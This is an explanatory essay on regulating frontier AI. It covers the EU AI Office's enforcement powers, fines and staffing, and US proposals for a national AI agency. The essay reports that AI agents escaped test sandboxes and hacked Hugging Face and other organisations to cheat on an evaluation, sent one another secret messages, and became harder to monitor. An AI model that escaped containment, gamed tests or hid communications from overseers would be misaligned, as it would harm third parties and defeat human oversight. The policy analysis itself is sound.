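# Can governments or international agencies regulate advanced AI, or should we rely on data-rich AI instead?

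## The question, the actors and the terms

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that companies build on them. Legislators in the United States and Europe have argued since at least 2023 about how to regulate it. Some people doubt that governments can regulate it at all, either individually or through an international body. They often propose using capable AI widely, with good data, and spending less time debating rules. Data-rich AI, in this sense, is AI that developers train on, or connect to, large amounts of accurate, relevant and representative data about its task.

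### Three claims

The doubt and the proposal contain three separate claims, and people who hold one of them often assume they've earned the others:

- Governments cannot regulate advanced AI effectively.
- Governments should not regulate it, because the cost would exceed the benefit.
- Deploying data-rich AI would do more good than regulating or debating regulation.

The claim that governments "cannot" regulate AI is about their ability. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, made it when he said that "no one in government" can get AI oversight right. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, published by the think tank Brookings, discusses his remark. President Trump made a milder version of the claim in September 2026, when he told reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for an outsider to get into. Neither remark implies that AI companies need no limits. Schmidt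 wants limits but would prefer that the companies set them.

A person can say that governments should not regulate advanced AI, because regulation would do more harm than good, and still think they are capable of it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and favours light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. That position only makes sense if Congress can write rules that work. The US vice president has also said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), but that preference is not evidence of what regulators could do if they tried.

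If a rule achieves nothing, no burden it imposes is justified, so a strong enough version of the claim that regulation cannot work would imply that it should not be tried. But most rules that fall short still achieve something. Motorway speed limits, for example, slow traffic even though many drivers break them.

It is also possible to think that national governments are the wrong tool and still want regulation. In Overcoming Bias' *Regulating Tech*, the economist Robin Hanson comments on the regulation chapter of a book called *Data Science in Context*, and one of the book's authors replies. The reply holds that AI and internet technologies are often "above-country", so that national institutions cannot work, and that existing international organisations often lack the right governance or expertise. The same author says plainly that the book does not argue against all regulation. It recommends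 building new institutions for the hard problems. (Hanson is wary of these, having watched working groups in the aerospace industry produce recommendations that sounded good and served their members.)

The claim for data-rich AI is different in kind because it compares two activities, regulating advanced AI and deploying data-rich AI. Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans saves a thousand lives a year. That would not show whether a government could stop a different model from helping someone attack a power grid. The comparison matters for policy only if the two activities compete for scarce resources, such as money, expert staff or legislators' attention, or if rules would block the deployment. Otherwise, a country can do both. Regulation could also fail while deployment delivers less than expected.

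### From the chip to the user

An advanced AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process batches of text, images and code, adjusting the weights after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Because the weights carry no labels, developers often can't explain a particular output. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as one reason why older laws are not enough, since someone whom an AI system has turned down for a job or a benefit may be unable to find out whether the decision was unfair.

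A trained model passes from a developer to a deployer and then to a user. OpenAI developed the model behind ChatGPT, Microsoft put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine, and a person typing a query into Bing was the user. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT itself. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and after that they have no practical way to withdraw them.

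A rule can apply at several points along this route.

Few companies design the most advanced chips, and chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and restrict their export. The counting is imperfect. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the hearings.

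The next point is training, where a government could require a developer to give notice of a large training run, or limit how fast a model's abilities grow. After that is release, where a rule can demand tests or official approval before the public gets access. Release is an obvious place for a checkpoint, but a rule that started there would come too late for damage a model does earlier. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

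The last point is use, where much of the European Union's AI Act applies. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. A second tier covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan.

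Hanson and the textbook agree on the slogan "regulate uses not technology", and the co-author's example is the self-driving car, where the main rules will concern road safety and hardly mention AI. This works well when the harm comes from a particular use, but less well when the same model can write a bank's letters and search for security holes. Rules on chips and training bind a small number of companies and reach every later use, but the regulator has to act before anyone knows exactly what the model will do. The claim that "governments cannot regulate AI" is therefore too vague to judge unless it's clear which stage of AI development or use it refers to, since someone could reasonably think it true of training and false of hiring software.

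### The vocabulary of regulation

Most of the terms in this debate come from older industries.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A public body whose main task is to oversee an activity. An AI agency has at least some power to demand information or impose duties. | The US Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, pilots and airlines. |
| Licensing | A rule that forbids developing or releasing a system until a public body has approved it. | A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. |
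| Standard | A shared specification of how a product or process should perform. | Mobile-phone standards let handsets from different makers use the same network. |
| Audit | An outside examiner's check on whether an organisation does what it says, or what the rules require. | An accounting firm examines a listed company's yearly accounts. |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. | A carmaker compensates people whom its faulty brakes injure. |
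| Ex ante rule | A rule that applies before harm occurs. | A new airliner design must pass safety tests before it carries passengers. |
| Ex post rule | A rule that applies after harm occurs or a fault appears. | A carmaker must recall and repair cars once a safety defect comes to light. |

The mix of these methods varies by industry. American drug law relies heavily on approval before sale. Under American car law, manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Both approaches count as regulation, so an argument against licensing AI models is not necessarily an argument against regulating them in other ways.

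Licensing attracts the most suspicion, even from some supporters of regulation. Brookings supports a new agency but compares a federal licence to a moat around a castle, because it adds costs for newcomers and moves competition from the market to a licensing office, where the largest companies have the most political influence. That would help explain why companies already ahead in AI liked the idea.

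The terms "standard" and "audit" cover both voluntary and compulsory measures. In a September 2026 accord with the White House, six companies each promised to bring in outside auditors, and they have since agreed to hire them by 31 December. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Listed companies' financial audits, by contrast, are compulsory and have legal deadlines.

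Liability needs no new agency because existing courts can enforce it. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in California over a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball reports both in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and adds that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. This is the usual weakness of leaving a new technology to the courts.

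### Who oversees AI in December 2026

- The European AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models (the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and fit into many products) and can demand information from them.
- Among American states, New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, while Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination faces a challenge in court from the AI company xAI, with the US Justice Department intervening in the case.
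- The US federal government has no AI agency in the full sense, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department, tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers.
- The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have orders to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework to go with it, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
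- The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agrees voluntary commitments and deadlines with the largest companies.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models and studies their risks but has no legal power to block a release.
- The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a state or a company.

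Of these bodies, only the European office and the American states work from statutes that put duties directly on the developers of advanced models.

### The agency debate since 2023

The idea of an AI agency reached a large audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new public body should license every AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the licence. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed the call within days. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, several senators from both parties backed a federal agency at the hearing. There were also calls for a world body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Altman thought America should go first, but added that "to be effective we do need something global" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI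 regulation in US Senate testimony*). Two days after the hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission whose remit would include AI.

Nine days after the hearing, however, Altman objected to the European Union's draft AI Act and said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. Altman explained that "the details really matter". That is fair, but it also shows how little a general request for regulation commits anyone to. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, his request had narrowed to "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

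Federal policy moved the same way. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that an executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The September accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has four commitments and no enforcement mechanism. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. His statement is an example of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can follow.

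Meanwhile the companies had gone back to asking for international rules. OpenAI proposed a global coalition under American leadership on 21 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already called for coordinated international action. But Trump said that the United States "rejects" a global approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

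On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. Constantin notes that they had not specified where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The 2023 proposal had at least included a public agency to check compliance and a penalty, the loss of the licence.

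Both elements have since appeared in bills in Congress. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI as of 4 December 2026, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the administration's practice has moved some way from its June order.

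## What it takes to regulate AI effectively, and how the European AI Office measures up

The American bills would create a regulator that can block a dangerous model. The European Union already has something close to one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to make a developer take a model off the European market. The first four months of this power are the best evidence so far on whether a government can regulate advanced AI, but judging them requires defining success.

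### What counts as effective

Regulation is effective if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. The cost is the regulator's budget, the companies' paperwork, and the value of useful products that the rule delays or prevents. Suppose expected harm would be €10 billion a year without a rule and €7 billion with it. The rule is effective if it costs €1 billion a year, but not if it costs €4 billion. An effective rule can still leave most of the harm in place, as a speed limit can when many drivers break it.

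H₀ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world without the rule. Researchers can compare road deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but they can't make that kind of comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened or an agency that is four months old. For a young regulator, it's more useful to ask whether it has what it would need to reduce harm at all.

Suppose a company is about to test a model in an environment that the model can break out of. To prevent this, a regulator needs information about how the company runs its tests, staff with the skill to recognise that the environment is weak, and the legal power to order a change and punish a refusal. That power has to reach the company even though its headquarters may be on another continent. The regulator also needs enough independence to give the order when the company or its home government objects, and enough speed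 to do all this before the model gets out.

That makes six conditions: information, skilled staff, legal power, reach, independence and speed. Strength in one can make up for some weakness in another, but a regulator that entirely lacks any of them will achieve very little. None of the six takes account of cost, so a regulator could meet them all and still do more harm than good if its rules were expensive enough.

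### What the Commission can order

The AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control among these harms. For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with companies but had no power to enforce them.

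It now has four powers of increasing severity. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must draw up, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company stays responsible for what they write.

If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outsiders to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

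Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can back all of this with a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

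Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. The July 2026 version of the official text applies the 3% limit to those refusals too. The difference matters because if the fine for refusing were lower than the fine for the violation that the information would reveal, a company with something to hide would be better off refusing.

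Legal power is the condition that the AI Office meets best. The main power it lacks is licensing. Developers must evaluate their most advanced models before release, but they mostly do this themselves, and no EU regulator has to approve the results.

### How much a fine deters

Whether a 3% fine is large enough depends on how likely a company is to pay it. Take an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, for which the maximum fine is €600 million. Suppose that it's thinking of skipping a safety measure that the Act requires, that the Commission has a 10% chance of detecting this, and that detection always leads to the maximum fine. The expected penalty is then

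0.10 × €600 million = €60 million.

A company that cares only about money will pay for the safety measure if it costs €40 million, but will skip it and risk the fine if it costs €100 million. With the same fine, the chance of detection would have to rise above one in six before the company would pay for the €100 million measure.

The number of inspectors can matter as much as the size of the fine. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would raise the expected penalty to €120 million, the same as doubling the maximum fine would. Hiring more inspectors requires a bigger budget, but not the new law needed to raise the maximum fine.

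Fines may deter less than the example suggests, because real fines are often below the maximum, the Act requires them to be proportionate, and a court may cut them years later. But the example also leaves out damage to reputation, which adds to the deterrent. A public finding that a company neglected safety could drive away customers, investors and staff.

Losing market access could hurt more than either. If the invented company earned a quarter of its turnover in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it €5 billion in revenue, more than eight times the maximum fine. But such a severe threat may be hard to use, because European customers would also lose the product.

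Deterrence also works only on choices. When OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026, no one at OpenAI had decided that they should. A fine can still influence how much a developer spends beforehand on making sure its models can't do this.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the problem of information

That attack came less than two weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the systems that run Hugging Face. They did this to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time,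 and the other was more capable and unreleased. The models spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters writes that technical details released at a security conference in August point to a collective of model instances sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but he cautions that being able to spot trouble in one such record doesn't mean being able to raise an alarm in time across millions of them.

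The public learned of the intrusion's origin from a post on OpenAI's website on 21 July (Toner, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). Ten days later, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public.

That is better than reading about an attack in a blog post, but the regulator's knowledge still came from the companies it was about to police. Although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology firms, fairly complains in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI.

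A later case went worse. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported in September that another incident had stayed secret for weeks. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, responded that the AI Office should get access to models and evaluate them independently "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". The Scientific Panel has similarly warned the Commission that many incidents may go unreported.

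The Commission has opened some channels that don't run through company management. People who work for AI developers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on someone else's model can report its developer. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, adds that the Commission may interview company staff during an investigation. These are sensible ways to learn about violations, but they won't help much with those that nobody inside the company has noticed.

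Direct access to models has come slowly. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, while OpenAI offered access to a comparable model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access. Three months is a long wait for a regulator that wants to learn what a model can do before criminals do. The Commission is now in a much better position because it can set a deadline for access and fine a company that misses it.

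### From the first requests to formal investigations

Accounts differ on when the AI Office first used its powers, mostly because they conflate two sets of requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

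The October date in other reports refers to the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. News of it broke on 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. Both had already voluntarily provided some documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has said that the first requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

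The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

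A gap of four and a half months between OpenAI's blog post and a possible investigation is roughly normal in Brussels. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, though Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously.

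But the models were inside Hugging Face for four days. No investigation at this pace could have interrupted them, and a faster one probably couldn't have either. This is a small example of the pacing problem. European law can prevent the next escape only if a developer has already tightened its test environments, whether to comply with a standing duty or for fear of a fine. Speed matters most when the AI Office decides which precautions to demand, and it had acted on that within three weeks.

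### Whether the Act reaches a test that goes wrong

The Commission may have no case, because the attacks happened during testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release.

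Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one that its developer had put into service (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Küsters also thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

A Commission official agreed that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

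The text partly supports the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although, as MLex (2026) points out, it's unclear how that applies to a model that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Digital SME Alliance seems to have the better argument. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents, and an exemption for models that haven't reached the market is a poor fit. This argument doesn't cover the more capable model, which OpenAI hadn't released. It also doesn't clearly apply to Anthropic, whose case depends on the status of its own models at the time.

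If Scannell is right, the Commission has no authority over the stage at which the best-known harm of the summer occurred. That would be a serious gap in this particular law, but lawmakers are already discussing whether to update it, and they could narrow an exemption that was written too broadly. Losing this dispute would therefore be weak evidence that governments cannot regulate advanced AI.

The developers of most leading models are American or Chinese, but the Commission has power over them because they want to sell in Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, and Christoph notes that those outside the code can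 expect more requests for information. A developer that stayed out of the European market would be much harder to regulate, even if its models could do damage there.

### Enough people, and enough nerve

Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By any of these counts, the safety team has little more than one person for each of the more than 30 companies answering questions.

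Soares makes clear that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts, and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil describes the expansion as if it were under way in July. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office is also still working out how to evaluate frontier models. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to build up the EU's evaluation capacity, with the aim of having it in operation by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on how to conduct evaluations. The Scientific Panel and hired specialists can provide some of the missing expertise, though Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified for the work.

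A small team can do a lot if it chooses its targets well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI oversight, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because a few dozen people can closely read the safety files of five or six developers, though they can't verify every claim. In the autumn, an open letter from several civil-society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

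Independence is harder to measure. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants European companies to build and adopt more AI and has to get along with Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". It counts in the Commission's favour that it announced the fine despite the risk to relations with Washington, but it had not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

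So far, the AI Office has preferred to talk to developers. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call compliance dialogues with developers their "first tool of choice" and add that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". A developer that trusts its regulator may admit to problems that the regulator would never find alone. The risk is that companies come to expect nothing worse than another conversation, whatever they do. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and four of those months have passed.

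Central enforcement by the AI Office prevents any single country from applying the AI Act more leniently to a frontier developer. By contrast, national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics have accused some of them of applying it inconsistently or with too few staff.

### The Omnibus delays

That protection does not cover most of the Act's other rules, some of which have been delayed. The requirements for high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act and delays the start by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, the start moved back a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

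National authorities will have to enforce many of these rules, and some governments have been slow to set up those authorities. The Act gave member states until August 2025 to name them. On 30 July 2026 the Commission was still saying that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating the authorities properly and giving them enough resources, which suggests that some had not done so.

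Supporters of the Omnibus call it simplification. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards that define in detail terms such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and those standards weren't ready. Forcing companies to comply before the standards are finished would add to the cost of the Act and do little to reduce harm. The Omnibus also eased the burden on some mid-sized firms, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* describes.

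The delay can also be read as a retreat, because a regulator whose deadlines move under pressure has less power than its statute suggests. People turned down for a job or a loan by a badly made system will go without the new protections for another sixteen months. Companies that prepared on time have learned that they didn't need to, and may prepare less for the next deadline.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, rejects the first reading but doesn't fully adopt the second. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changed this more in appearance than in substance, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right about the burden, companies will face the same costs in December 2027, and the public will have gained nothing from the sixteen-month wait.

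The Omnibus can fairly be called a retreat on most high-risk uses, unless the new dates hold, but not on advanced AI. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and added a ninth ban to the Act. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, which means more work for the same few dozen people.

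## The case for a national AI agency

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but no one in the US government can do what the European AI Office can: demand a developer's documents, or take a model off the market. Several bills in Congress would change that. The argument for them goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI can seriously harm people who had no part in building or buying it.
2. The developers hold most of the information needed to judge the danger.
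3. Courts act too late when the harm is severe or irreversible.
4. Existing regulators, which mostly cover one industry each, leave gaps.
5. So the country needs a public body whose main task is to oversee advanced AI.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests in July 2026, but it had to deal with the intrusion.

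Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn a company an extra $2 billion but have a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion, more than twice the gain. A company that cares only about its own profit will release the model early anyway.

The best objection is that AI has positive externalities too. A model that helps chemists find a new drug benefits patients who never pay the developer, so an agency that delays the model also harms outsiders. This is a good reason to make an agency count benefits, but not to do without one. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would count them, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer has done enough about catastrophic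 risk under the bill when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Estimating the benefits or the risk will be much harder than in an example with invented numbers.

Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, and some have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill's sponsors list such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up. OpenAI's pause later that month suggests that the promises have some value, but it came only after an agent had escaped.

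### Who knows what

A developer knows how it built its test environments, what its models did in them and how often something went wrong, while outsiders mostly know what the developer chooses to publish. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. An agency with a legal right to information could fix some of this gap in knowledge.

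In *AI Doesn't Need Regulator, It Needs Referee*, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, supports modest disclosure rules but says they shouldn't reassure anyone much, because model testing has "limited reliability". Developers also sometimes don't know what their systems are doing, so an agency can't get that information from them. According to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and were sending each other secret messages.

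An agency can still order a company to investigate, though. Regulators also need much information that test scores don't provide. For example, an inspector can check whether a supposedly sealed environment has a route to the internet without knowing everything the model might do. Liccardo's point seems to me strongest against any system that treats a passed test as proof of safety.

### Why the courts aren't enough

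A court can award damages, but only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. People who prefer liability reply that a company that expects to pay for damage will try to avoid causing it. In the example above, a company that expected to pay in full would face $5 billion of expected liability and would wait the three months.

A company cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth $100 billion, a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected liability of at most 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion it gains by releasing early, so it releases early. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the damage and what the company can pay, but insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and compensation does little for people who have died.

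Liability works best for harms that companies can afford to pay for, and it's useful alongside an agency. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, treats liability for severe harms as the plan's backstop.

### Strengthening existing agencies first

When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, she said that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books". Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* agrees with her but notes that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. It argues that separate decisions by the regulators of trade, communications and finance don't amount to a national policy.

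For most uses of AI, governments should strengthen existing regulators first. A new agency needs years to hire staff, write rules and win its first court cases, while the aviation regulator already has inspectors who understand aircraft. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans still has to obey lending law, and a second regulator would mainly add paperwork.

It's less convincing for a general-purpose model that nobody has put to a particular use yet. No industry regulator had the job of inspecting OpenAI's test environment before the July attack. Criminal law doesn't fill the gap. A June 2026 executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), but no one at OpenAI told the models to attack.

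CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests models, is the natural body to strengthen. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should at first check developers' compliance itself, because there isn't yet an independent private market for such checks.

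If Congress gave CAISI the power to compel developers, it would in effect create an AI agency. The three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already sits. Whether Congress creates a new agency or strengthens CAISI therefore matters less than which powers it grants. Even if an agency is needed, the one Congress sets up might not meet that need, because the companies might come to steer its decisions.

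### How the main designs would work

The Brookings proposal would create a digital agency to cover online platforms as well as AI. The agency would identify a risk, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and its staff would write a code of behaviour with industry experts. It would then decide whether the code was good enough, check that companies followed it and penalise those that didn't. This would be faster than passing a law for each problem. But it suits a first catastrophe much less well than recurring harms, where the agency can improve the code after each failure.

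Under licensing, a regulator checks a model before its release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create something close to licensing. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers that didn't comply couldn't deploy such a model or release its weights for download. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

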